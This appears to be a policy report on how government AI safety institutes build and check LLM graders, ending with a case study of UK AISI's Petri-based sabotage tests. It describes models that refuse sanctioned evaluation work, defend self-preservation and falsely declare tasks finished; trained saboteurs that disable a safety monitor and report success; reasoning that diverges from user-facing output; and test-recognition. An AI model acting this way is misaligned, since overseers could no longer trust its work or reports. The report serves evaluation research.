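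The marked transcripts stay useful for longer than the grader. If the institute keeps all 10,000, it can fine-tune a newer open-weight model on them for another few hundred dollars, though it still has to add fresh examples because new targets will behave in ways the old ones didn't. A model trained from scratch can't be replaced this cheaply, which is probably the strongest argument against building one.

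Another objection is that nobody outside the institute would notice the grader's errors. A commercial model has millions of users, some of whom discover its quirks and complain, while a government grader might have fifty users who all learned the same rubric. The institute could let a tested company dispute individual verdicts, much as a bank can ask the Fed to reconsider its capital buffer, and have an expert decide each dispute without seeing the grader's score. This would catch false alarms, but companies have no reason to report violations the grader missed, so experts would still have to check some of the transcripts it passed.

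Staffing is the hardest problem. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million would pay for 28 people and nothing else. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a basic version of its work and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. Computing accounts for less than a tenth of these budgets, although running the model being evaluated is getting more expensive. UK AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

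Even a well-funded team can lose its people. The government hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months, ABC News reports. If the few people who understand a fine-tuned grader leave, their successors may not know why it behaves as it does. Free, well-documented software makes turnover easier to handle, since a newcomer may already have used it elsewhere. Recruiting from AI companies also helps, but it creates the ties that cooling-off periods are meant to limit.

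An in-house evaluator also does not protect an institute from its own government. The Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help run CAISI months before news emerged of the plan to move its staff, according to the account relayed by Reuters. The centre's responsibilities are not set out in law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill to change that, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until the law protects the institute, a minister who dislikes a finding could in principle have the grader retrained or the report withheld. The minister would at least find it harder to change a commercial grader that anyone can rent.

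### Sharing one evaluator among governments

Governments can reduce several of these problems by sharing the work. Other governments already use UK AISI's Inspect software, and UK AISI says it helped CAISI adopt its tools for containing agents. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together, and in 2026 UK AISI agreed to work with Australia's institute on evaluation methods.

A shared grader would be a bigger step. If the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science divided the 10,000 transcripts equally, each would need one expert for about six months instead of five years. They could also all mark some of the same transcripts, and any disagreements would show where the rubric was unclear. No single government could quietly change the grader if the others held copies.

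A shared grader could lead every country to make the same mistake. Barr feared that banks would neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, producing a "model monoculture". If ten institutes used one grader and all found a model safe, their findings would amount to a single opinion. More copies of the grader would also make a leak to a company more likely. And governments don't always trust one another with these tests. The White House, for example, asked American companies to keep new models from UK AISI.

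If governments shared the marked transcripts and the training method instead of the finished grader, each could fine-tune a different open-weight model. A fault in one base model then wouldn't affect every country's grader, though the graders' errors would still overlap because models from different makers often make the same mistakes. The tested companies would have to agree to let their transcripts cross borders. Tests of open-weight models don't need this permission, so they would be the easiest place to start.

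### What a large institute and a small one can do

An institute the size of UK AISI could realistically build a grader now by fine-tuning an open-weight model. It has the computing power, the software and enough specialists to mark the examples. It should begin with a task that comes up in every evaluation and whose rubric rarely changes, such as deciding whether the target model complied with a harmful request. It shouldn't begin with frontier science, because fine-tuning on a few thousand answers won't give a weaker model chemistry knowledge it lacks. Training a grader from scratch would use money and staff that could do more good almost anywhere else in the evaluation.

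An institute with ten technical staff shouldn't try to train a grader alone. It can install Inspect, use tests that a program can score where possible, and run an unmodified open-weight model or a grader shared by a larger partner. Its experts' time is better spent marking a few hundred answers in one field or language that other institutes cover badly. The institute could use the marked answers to check any grader it borrows, and could share them in return.

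## Checking a grader against people and correcting its scores

An institute has to measure how often its grader is wrong, however carefully it chose or trained the grader. It does this by having people label some of the target's outputs, called a *validation sample*, and comparing their labels with the grader's. The comparison gives the grader's *sensitivity*, which is the share of real violations it flags, and its *specificity*, which is the share of non-violating outputs it leaves unflagged. The institute can use these two figures to correct a biased score, whoever made the grader.

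### What the official guidance covers

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for checking a grader against people on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders or rubrics and measuring how well they agree. To correct the scores, it suggests prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine verdicts.

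The guide calls for evaluators to check the grader for bias but gives no advice on whose model to use. NIST's notice about AI 800-2, the draft practices the Network built its guide on, doesn't mention who makes the grader either. Some of the Network's members, however, chose a grader from a third model family to avoid favouritism when they tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

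The guide mainly covers capability tests. It excludes tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. In these tests a grader usually looks for violations, and the tests are harder to validate because violations may be rare.

### How often graders disagree with people

The Network's joint testing exercises provide the best public evidence on how government testers' graders compare with people. In the exercise described by Vij and colleagues, institutes from nine members tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, and native speakers checked the grader's verdicts. The native speakers' verdicts differed from the grader's on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the languages. The rates of disagreement were highest in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent).

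The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the test.

Graders did worse when they had to judge the actions of AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. A large closed grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language. A smaller open-weight grader, whose developer said it supported only English, disagreed on 23 to 41 per cent. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the averages as about 23 and 28 per cent.

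In most languages, both graders were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. Some of their errors were basic. They classified a request for an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts as benign. In another case, a grader noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

A disagreement rate doesn't show which kind of error the grader makes. Agents passed about 35 per cent of the tasks in this exercise, so human graders would mark about 65 of every 100 tasks as failed. If a grader disagrees with them on 23 tasks and all 23 are missed failures, its sensitivity is 65 per cent and its specificity is 100 per cent. If the errors are split evenly between missed failures and false alarms, its sensitivity is 82 per cent and its specificity is 67 per cent. Low disagreement can also be misleading when violations are rare. If 2 per cent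 of transcripts contain a violation, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 98 per cent of the time.

### Labelling a validation sample

The institute first needs a rubric that people and the grader will interpret in the same way. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each of 12 everyday tasks. They made the criteria factual where possible, asking, for example, whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for software) rather than "sensitive information". They didn't count a criterion if the agent never reached the step where it could leak anything, and they tracked how often this happened because an agent that fails early can otherwise look safe. Graders still interpreted some criteria differently from people.

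Next, the institute draws a separate sample for each maker's models. Using the same grader for every model, as the Network advises, keeps the rubric constant, but the grader's error rates can still differ between makers. Error rates also vary with subject and language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found graders unreliable at spotting unsafe financial advice but better at spotting overt harm such as violence. An institute therefore shouldn't use a sensitivity measured on violent content to correct scores for financial advice.

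UK AISI has checked graders in roughly this way for years. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, which Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote before February 2025, describes how experts graded about 50 of a new system's answers for each set of questions. The institute generally repeated the check when a model was much stronger than earlier ones or came from a new family. To look for bias, it compared the share of answers the experts marked correct with the share the grader marked correct. It had found no sign that graders favoured their own outputs.

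Fifty answers are enough to reveal a poor grader when many of the answers are right and many are wrong. They are too few to rule out a small bias, since a bias of 4 percentage points would change only two grades. They are also too few to test how well a grader detects rare violations, since a sample of 50 transcripts will include only about four violations if 8 per cent of transcripts contain one.

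The people who label the sample shouldn't know which model produced each output or how the grader scored it. Otherwise they may favour a particular maker, or defer to the grader and make it look more accurate than it is. The institute can remove the models' names, mix the makers' outputs, and reveal the grader's verdicts only after people have submitted their labels. Vij and colleagues recommended blind testing after their exercise. In the next exercise, the organisers kept the graders' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, but Seah and colleagues describe them as "available as a reference", so the labelling may not have been fully blind.

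If the institute uses the labels to improve the grader's prompt, it needs fresh labels to measure the grader's remaining errors, just as it holds back questions when it tunes the target's prompts.

### Correcting the score

Flagged transcripts include real violations that the grader caught and innocent cases that it flagged by mistake. If *p* is the true violation rate, *q* the share of transcripts flagged, *se* the sensitivity and *sp* the specificity, then:

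*q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p = (q + sp − 1) ÷ (se + sp − 1)*

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied it to model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation.

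Suppose a grader flags 6 per cent of transcripts from company A's models and 9 per cent from company B's. Its specificity is 0.99 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.60 for A's models and 0.90 for B's, perhaps because company A made the grader.

*Company A: (0.06 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.59 = 8.5 per cent*

*Company B: (0.09 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.89 = 9.0 per cent*

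The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to half a point, so most of it came from the grader's errors. For example, among 10,000 transcripts from company A, about 847 contain violations. The grader catches 508 of these and wrongly flags about 92 of the 9,153 transcripts without violations, for a total of 600 flags.

### Why each maker's models need their own sample

Labelling is expensive, so an institute may be tempted to measure the grader once and apply the result to every model. In the example, a sample with equal numbers of violations from each company would give a sensitivity of 0.75.

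| | Company A's models | Company B's models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 6.0% | 9.0% | 3.0 points |
| Corrected with one shared sensitivity (0.75) | 6.8% | 10.8% | 4.1 points |
| Corrected with separate sensitivities | 8.5% | 9.0% | 0.5 points |

The shared correction makes the comparison worse than no correction, because it divides both results by *se + sp − 1*, a measure of the grader's quality known as Youden's J. This enlarges the false gap along with any real one, and does so more when J is small.

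*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known correct answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The uncorrected grades put it 12 to 13 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 22 to 33 points behind, with margins of error that clearly excluded the true difference.

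Fiedler could have predicted the trouble from the validation sample. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma 4 was also much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's, even though the two Gemma models belong to the same family, and it scored Gemma 3 too low. An institute therefore can't tell whether to correct scores up or down just from knowing who made the models.

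Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing a sample, but the shared correction can still mislead when the check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 6 to 9 points. When two models are close, even a small error in the correction can make one wrongly appear better than the other.

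### How certain the corrected rate is

The correction is only as precise as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the grader's sensitivity of 0.60 for company A comes from catching 30 of 50 known violations. The true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 0.46 to 0.72, which puts A's violation rate between roughly 7 and 11 per cent. If the grader caught 45 of 50 violations by B's models, B's rate is between about 8 and 10 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the institute can't tell which company's models break the rules more often.

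A's range is wider because the grader misses more of the violations by A's models. To estimate A's rate as precisely as B's, the institute would need about five times as many known violations by A's models. A grader that is lenient towards its maker's models can therefore still produce a reliable estimate, but only with much more human labelling.

Small errors in the estimate of specificity also matter when violations are rare, because most transcripts contain none. If the true specificity is 0.98 instead of 0.99, A's corrected rate falls from 8.5 to 6.9 per cent and B's from 9.0 to 8.0. The formula can also give a negative rate, for example when a grader with a specificity of 0.99 flags only 0.8 per cent of transcripts. False alarms could then account for every flag, so the institute hasn't shown that there were any violations.

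*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry these uncertainties into the final figure. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. In a sample of 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of papers and varying the sensitivity and specificity within the range that chance could explain. They used the middle 95 per cent of the results as the margin of error. This margin assumes that the error rates from the 164 pairs hold for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

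The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, and the second estimate has a wider margin of error. An institute that includes this uncertainty but treats the grader as perfect will still overstate its confidence in the results.

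### Finding enough violations

At a true rate of 8.5 per cent, people have to read about 590 random transcripts to find 50 violations. If each takes an hour, that is 590 hours of work for one company's models. The institute can find violations faster by labelling a larger share of the flagged transcripts, but it then has to weight the results.

Suppose people label 200 of the 600 flagged transcripts from A's models and 400 of the 9,400 unflagged ones, and find 169 violations in the first group and 14 in the second. Each labelled transcript represents 3 transcripts in the flagged group and 23.5 in the unflagged group, so the grader caught about 507 violations and missed about 329, a sensitivity of 61 per cent. Dividing 169 by the 183 violations found would give 92 per cent, which is too high because people labelled a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts.

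Finding 9 or 20 missed violations instead of 14 would change the result considerably, so most of the remaining effort should go into reading more unflagged transcripts. An institute that has people check only the transcripts the grader flagged can't measure sensitivity.

### Combining human labels with the grader's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference begins with the human labels and uses the grader to make them more precise. In the version that Fiedler tested, the estimate is:

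*human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all transcripts − grader's rate in the sample)*

Suppose people label 600 random transcripts from A's models and find violations in 9 per cent. The grader flags 7 per cent of this sample but only 6 per cent of all 10,000 transcripts, so the sample probably has a higher rate of violations than the full set. The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts match the human labels. Here it would be about 0.8, which lowers the estimate from 9 to 8.2 per cent. The 600 labels are then about as informative as 1,100 would be without a grader.

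If the grader is no better than chance, λ falls to zero and the institute uses only the human estimate. A poor grader therefore saves little labelling but doesn't distort the result much, whereas the correction formula becomes very unstable when the grader is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found that prediction-powered inference was more precise than the correction formula for yes-or-no verdicts. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference was the only method that ranked the better model first, although it overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

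Prediction-powered inference needs a sample that represents the target's ordinary outputs. The correction formula can instead use violations the institute has collected over time, provided the grader is as likely to catch them as the target's own violations. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for common outcomes, such as whether a target answers a laboratory question correctly, but the correction formula is often the only practical choice for rare misconduct.

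### UK AISI's regression method

Many graders give a score from 1 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. For these, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian regression that estimates the grader's bias and the target's performance together. It assumes that every answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale, which cut-off points divide into the ten scores. Simplified, the position is:

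*baseline + grader term × (+1 for the grader, −1 for a person) + model term × (+1 for model A, −1 for model B)*

The grader term is half the average gap between the grader and people. If the term is −0.2, the grader's scores are on average 0.4 lower than people's on the hidden scale. The Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each term, so the institute can see whether the gap is likely to be real and large enough to matter.

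The grader term measures average strictness, not accuracy. A grader that scores ten good answers too low and ten bad ones too high can have a grader term of zero. A single grader term also can't reveal favouritism, because it applies equally to every model.

To look for favouritism, Dubois and colleagues add a separate term for each combination of grader and model. An institute should then compare the gap between the grader's scores and people's scores for one maker's models with the same gap for another's. If the grader is 0.4 more generous than people to A's models but only 0.1 more generous to B's, the favouritism is 0.3. In a pass-or-fail test, a shift of that size would make a violation rate of 10 per cent look like about 7.6 per cent. Without human scores, the regression, like any comparison of two graders, couldn't show which of them was biased.

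The method can also show why graders and people disagree. In one example, agreement was very low but rose substantially once the researchers adjusted for each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement was a consistent difference that an institute could correct for. The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover a bias but not how biased real graders are. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* links to free software for running the analysis.

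### When there are no known violations

A grader is hardest to check on behaviour that nobody has yet seen in the target, such as sabotage. If a target sabotages one task in 2,000, people who read 600 random transcripts have a 74 per cent chance of finding no sabotage. If they find none, they can still measure the grader's specificity but not its sensitivity, because they have no examples of sabotage to test it on.

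Suppose the grader flags none of 10,000 transcripts. What the institute can conclude then depends on a sensitivity that it doesn't know.

| Assumed sensitivity | Highest violation rate consistent with no flags (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 330 |

The institute can use another grader to search for violations, but comparing the two may overstate the first grader's sensitivity. If the second grader finds 20 violations and the first flagged 16 of them, the first appears to catch 80 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because graders often miss the same cases.

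The other option is to plant violations. Experts can edit an innocent transcript so that the agent deletes a safety check, or instruct a model to commit sabotage and record what it does. The institute mixes these transcripts with ordinary ones and counts how many of the planted violations the grader catches. Airports test their screeners in the same way, using software that adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. The institute should plant violations that are equally hard to detect in each maker's transcripts, partly to learn whether the grader is more lenient with one maker.

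Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. An edit can leave a break in style or logic, and a model told to commit sabotage has less reason to hide it than one that does so on its own initiative. Experts can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of. If a grader catches 90 per cent of the planted cases but only 45 per cent of the real ones, the corrected violation rate will be half the true rate. Fiedler warns that his checks can't detect such a mismatch between the validation sample and the outputs under test.

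An institute can limit the problem by planting violations at several levels of difficulty and reporting the grader's sensitivity at each level. If the grader catches 48 of 50 obvious cases but only 15 of 50 subtle ones, the institute can rule out frequent obvious sabotage but not occasional subtle sabotage. The people who label transcripts also miss violations, so the institute should give them some planted cases without telling them.

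### When human labels also fail

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose people label 1,000 transcripts, 85 of which contain real violations. They find all 85 but also mislabel 2 per cent of the innocent transcripts, or about 18. A perfect grader would seem to miss 18 of 103 violations, and its measured sensitivity would be 83 per cent. If people and the grader overlook the same subtle violations, however, the grader looks better than it is.

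Experts may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Annotators in the agent exercise disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send medical data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The answer can also depend on the country. The Canadian team in the earlier exercise pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations was harmless there.

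More labels won't settle such cases if the rubric is unclear. The institute can have at least two people label each transcript separately, then rewrite any criterion they often disagree on. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen treat disagreement between experts as a sign of either poor guidance or a poor grader. If reasonable people still disagree after the rewrite, the institute should report the violation rate under both the strict and the lenient reading of the criterion.

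Some of the target's work may be too difficult for the experts to judge. An expert who can't tell whether a new laboratory method would work can't label it correctly, and two experts may agree only because they share a misconception. The institute then needs evidence that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as a laboratory experiment, a program that checks the result or a proof that software can verify. Experts can also check individual steps when they can't judge the whole answer. If none of this is possible, the institute has no reliable way to measure the grader's errors, and should publish the score as one model's unverified rating of another model's work.

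## Red-teaming with a commercial model: UK AISI's sabotage tests

An institute can correct a grader's errors by having people mark the same transcripts, but this doesn't work for a red-teaming model, because it helps to create the transcripts. If the red-teaming model stages a situation so badly that the target recognises a test, the target may behave well only for that reason, and experts reading the transcript will still record good behaviour.

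Suppose a target would sabotage 20 of 1,000 tasks in real use. The red-teaming model imitates all 1,000 tasks but makes 10 of those 20 look like tests, so the target sabotages only the other 10. The grader catches 8 of them. Experts who read every transcript could raise the count only to 10, because the target didn't sabotage the 10 tasks that looked like tests.

UK AISI's sabotage tests are probably the best-documented case of a government using a commercial model to red-team frontier models. The institute used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker against OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 itself. It ran the tests with Petri, a tool that Anthropic also made.

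### How Petri runs a test

Anthropic released Petri as free software in October 2025, after UK AISI had used an early version to build tests for Sonnet 4.5. Petri uses a red-teaming model, a target model and a grader, which its documentation calls the auditor, the target and the judge.

A researcher starts by describing a scenario in plain English. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the red-teaming model has to play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support irrational plans. The target does not receive these instructions.

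The red-teaming model then writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), describes any tools the target may use, and sends the first message. The user in the example has been awake for two days, wants to empty a savings account that night, and asks for help planning a drive to Nevada.

After each reply from the target, the red-teaming model writes the user's next message or invents the result of a tool the target tried to use. If the target asks to open a file, for example, the red-teaming model makes up the contents. By default, the exchange can last up to 30 turns.

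The red-teaming model can also *roll back* the conversation. This returns the target to an earlier point with no memory of what followed, while the red-teaming model keeps the full history. If the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the red-teaming model can go back, leave out any mention of the savings and ask for ideas for a spontaneous road trip.

When the conversation ends, the grader reads all of its branches, scores the target from 1 to 10 on a list of behaviours, and explains each score in writing. It also rates the test itself, including whether the red-teaming model carried out the scenario properly and how plausible the setting was. Researchers can choose a model from any developer for each role. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* identifies a weak red-teaming model as the most common cause of disappointing results.

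### A simulated research assistant

UK AISI wanted to know whether a model working inside an AI company would secretly do safety research badly, perhaps to stop researchers from changing its values or those of its successors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute simulated such a job.

The team varied four things across the scenarios. The first was the aim of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report wrongdoing that hasn't happened. The second was the task, such as writing training examples or summarising experiments. The other two were whether the research would change the target itself or another model, and whether the target worked alone or with a user. For comparison, some scenarios had ordinary aims, such as improving a model's mathematics.

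Sonnet 4.5 ran every test. The team chose it because it did best in their qualitative assessments of several models, though they published no scores from that comparison.

The red-teaming model tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results when it had too little guidance. The team therefore gave it a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt for the target. Together, these imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at work inside Anthropic. To make the imitation accurate, the team intercepted the requests Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and copied its tools.

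None of the four models sabotaged the research, as far as the team could tell. The grader flagged some transcripts, but people who read a subset of them found only false alarms. In most of these, the target had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one.

Rollback makes other results harder to count. Suppose the red-teaming model rolls back twice, creating three branches, and the target says it may be in a test only in the first. Counting only the last branch gives zero cases of suspicion, counting suspicion in any branch gives one, and averaging across branches gives a third. Souly and colleagues measured suspicion in all three ways.

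The red-teaming model's instructions also affected the results. Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to "get the target model to sneakily sabotage the task", and it sometimes responded by making ordinary research sound troubling. In one case, it turned a task to improve a model's mathematics into one to train models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching the pupils, which targets sometimes refused to do. When the team removed the instruction and similar wording, Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer tasks as a target, but Opus 4.5, from the same maker, refused slightly more.

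### Who checked for missed sabotage

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to tune the grader without confirmed examples of sabotage. They relied on human review instead, but the review they describe covers flagged transcripts. They don't report systematically reading the unflagged ones or planting violations to measure how many the grader missed. The tests therefore give good evidence that the flagged cases were harmless, but much weaker evidence that there was no sabotage in the unflagged ones.

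An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much a Petri-style audit can miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work without teaching them to hide it. They ran the company's internal version of Petri on the three saboteurs and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it had solved the problem.

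The automated audit's scores and summary report revealed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then reviewed the results for up to two hours and correctly identified all five models. The grader had flagged nearly all of the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the summary report omitted it, and the averages combined it with other odd behaviour, which made it hard to see.

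This supports UK AISI's decision to read flagged transcripts instead of relying on averages. But these saboteurs were overt, and their reasoning sometimes included an explicit intent to harm Anthropic. A target that made a subtle error and gave a plausible excuse would look much like the false alarms that UK AISI's reviewers dismissed. The team couldn't completely rule out that some of those were real sabotage attempts.

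### When Claude refused to help the institute

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the simulated research. They sometimes argued that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances, or that models should be free to report wrongdoing. They also objected to helping train themselves and to changing models in public use without human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

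These refusals weaken the finding that no model committed sabotage, because a model that openly declines a task has no chance to sabotage it in secret. When working alone, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often declared the task finished without attempting it, though they sometimes reconsidered and did the work after two or three automated reminders. The two models therefore had fewer real opportunities for sabotage than the number of scenarios suggests.

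Claude also refused to help the institute's own staff. In the first case, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to reformat text that described the scenarios. It declined because it would not assist research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities.

In the second case, a researcher was using Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models under test would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models about their situation and to damaging the integrity of evaluations. It complied after the researcher added a Q&A file explaining why the research mattered. Opus 4.5 still refused with the file.

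Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal. But UK AISI was relying on Sonnet 4.5 to deceive the targets, which is close to what the model refused to help with in the chat. An open refusal delays the institute's work, whereas a red-teaming model that wrote a milder scenario without saying so would make the target look safer. There is no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 did this, but an institute can check by comparing each conversation with the scenario the researchers wrote.

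### The institute's ties to Anthropic

Several parts of the study depended on Anthropic, and they could bias the comparison with GPT-5 in different directions.

| Tie | How it could make Claude look safer | How it could make Claude look worse | Does the study test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic made Petri | Anthropic uses Petri on its own models and may already have fixed the faults it finds | Petri may be best at finding faults that Anthropic has seen in Claude | Partly. The team compared its version with the original, but only for realism |
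| Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests | It may go easy on related models or overlook their faults | It may know better how to provoke related models | No. The study used one red-teaming model |
| The team designed the safety scenarios after trying out Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 | Little risk | The scenarios target subjects that Claude objects to | Partly. Ordinary research tasks served as a comparison |
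| The setting imitates Claude Code, and the realism data come from staff use of it | GPT-5 may treat an unfamiliar setting as a game and behave carelessly | GPT-5 may recognise the test and behave better than usual | Only for Claude models |
| The institute could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's | The reasoning can show that a suspicious action was an honest mistake | The reasoning can reveal bad intentions that GPT-5's transcripts would hide | No |
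| Anthropic provided Opus 4.5 before its release | The institute may soften a finding to keep its access | Little risk | No experiment could settle this |

The last tie is what auditors call an intimidation threat to independence. The paper doesn't identify the model behind the grader, so the grader may be another tie.

To measure realism, the team collected records of Claude Code sessions from the institute's own staff, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks again in the simulated setting. Each target model then read pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and had to pick out the simulated one. Opus 4.5 did best, with 62 per cent accuracy, and most of the others did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 was not given this comparison. The results therefore show that the setting was convincing to Claude,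 but not whether it was convincing to GPT-5.

The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, even for Claude. The targets often noted that the situation was unusually sensitive, which is hard to avoid when a test is about sabotage. In 74 per cent of comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 still judged the institute's version less test-like than the original Petri's.

The institute's uneven access to the targets' reasoning probably affected how often it counted them as suspecting a test without being asked. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason first and 26.5 per cent when it couldn't. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 17.1 and 12.7 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning, and the model writes little text when it uses tools.

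UK AISI could have measured this effect with little extra work by deleting the reasoning from the Claude transcripts and grading them again. Any fall in the number of flags would show how much the extra access contributed. The team instead tested Claude with its reasoning turned off, which is a weaker check because it can also change how Claude behaves.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary from November 2025, disclosed that Anthropic had made Petri and that the tests were part of a collaboration with the company. It covered only the three Claude models and didn't mention that a Claude model had run the tests. The full paper, published in April 2026, disclosed the Claude model's role and reported the comparison with GPT-5.

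Anthropic has since weakened the tie through Petri by handing the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that others would regard the results as neutral. The transfer doesn't affect which model an institute chooses for red-teaming.

### Continuing someone else's sabotage

In April 2026 the institute published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which reports results for four newer Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The suite had grown to 297 scenarios, and the models worked without human intervention. Again, none of them sabotaged the research on its own initiative, and human reviewers attributed the cases flagged by the grader to grader error. Even if the grader missed nothing, a model that passed all 297 scenarios once could still have a sabotage rate of up to about 1 per cent.

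Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help, so the sabotage result is more informative for them than for the earlier models.

The institute added a test in which the sabotage had already begun. A separate model wrote a history of an agent reasoning about sabotage and acting on it, and the institute cut the history off at various points. It then presented the history to the target model as the target's own earlier work. The target could correct the damage or continue the sabotage.

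| Target | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued a history that contained reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user differed from its private reasoning in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview's rate was so much higher.

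These tests give the institute its first examples of real sabotage by the targets. It can use them to measure how much its grader misses, though a model that continues sabotage may be easier to catch than one that starts it.

The results could also depend on which company made the model that writes the histories. A target may be more likely to continue text that resembles its own, so a Claude model might continue a history more readily if another Claude model wrote it. A history written by a rival's model might contain signs that the target didn't do the earlier work. The institute's summary doesn't identify the model that wrote the histories or the one that graded the results.

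### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated cyber test

In September 2026 the institute used a similar method on GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI says Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted such an attack on a real target during its July cyber tests.

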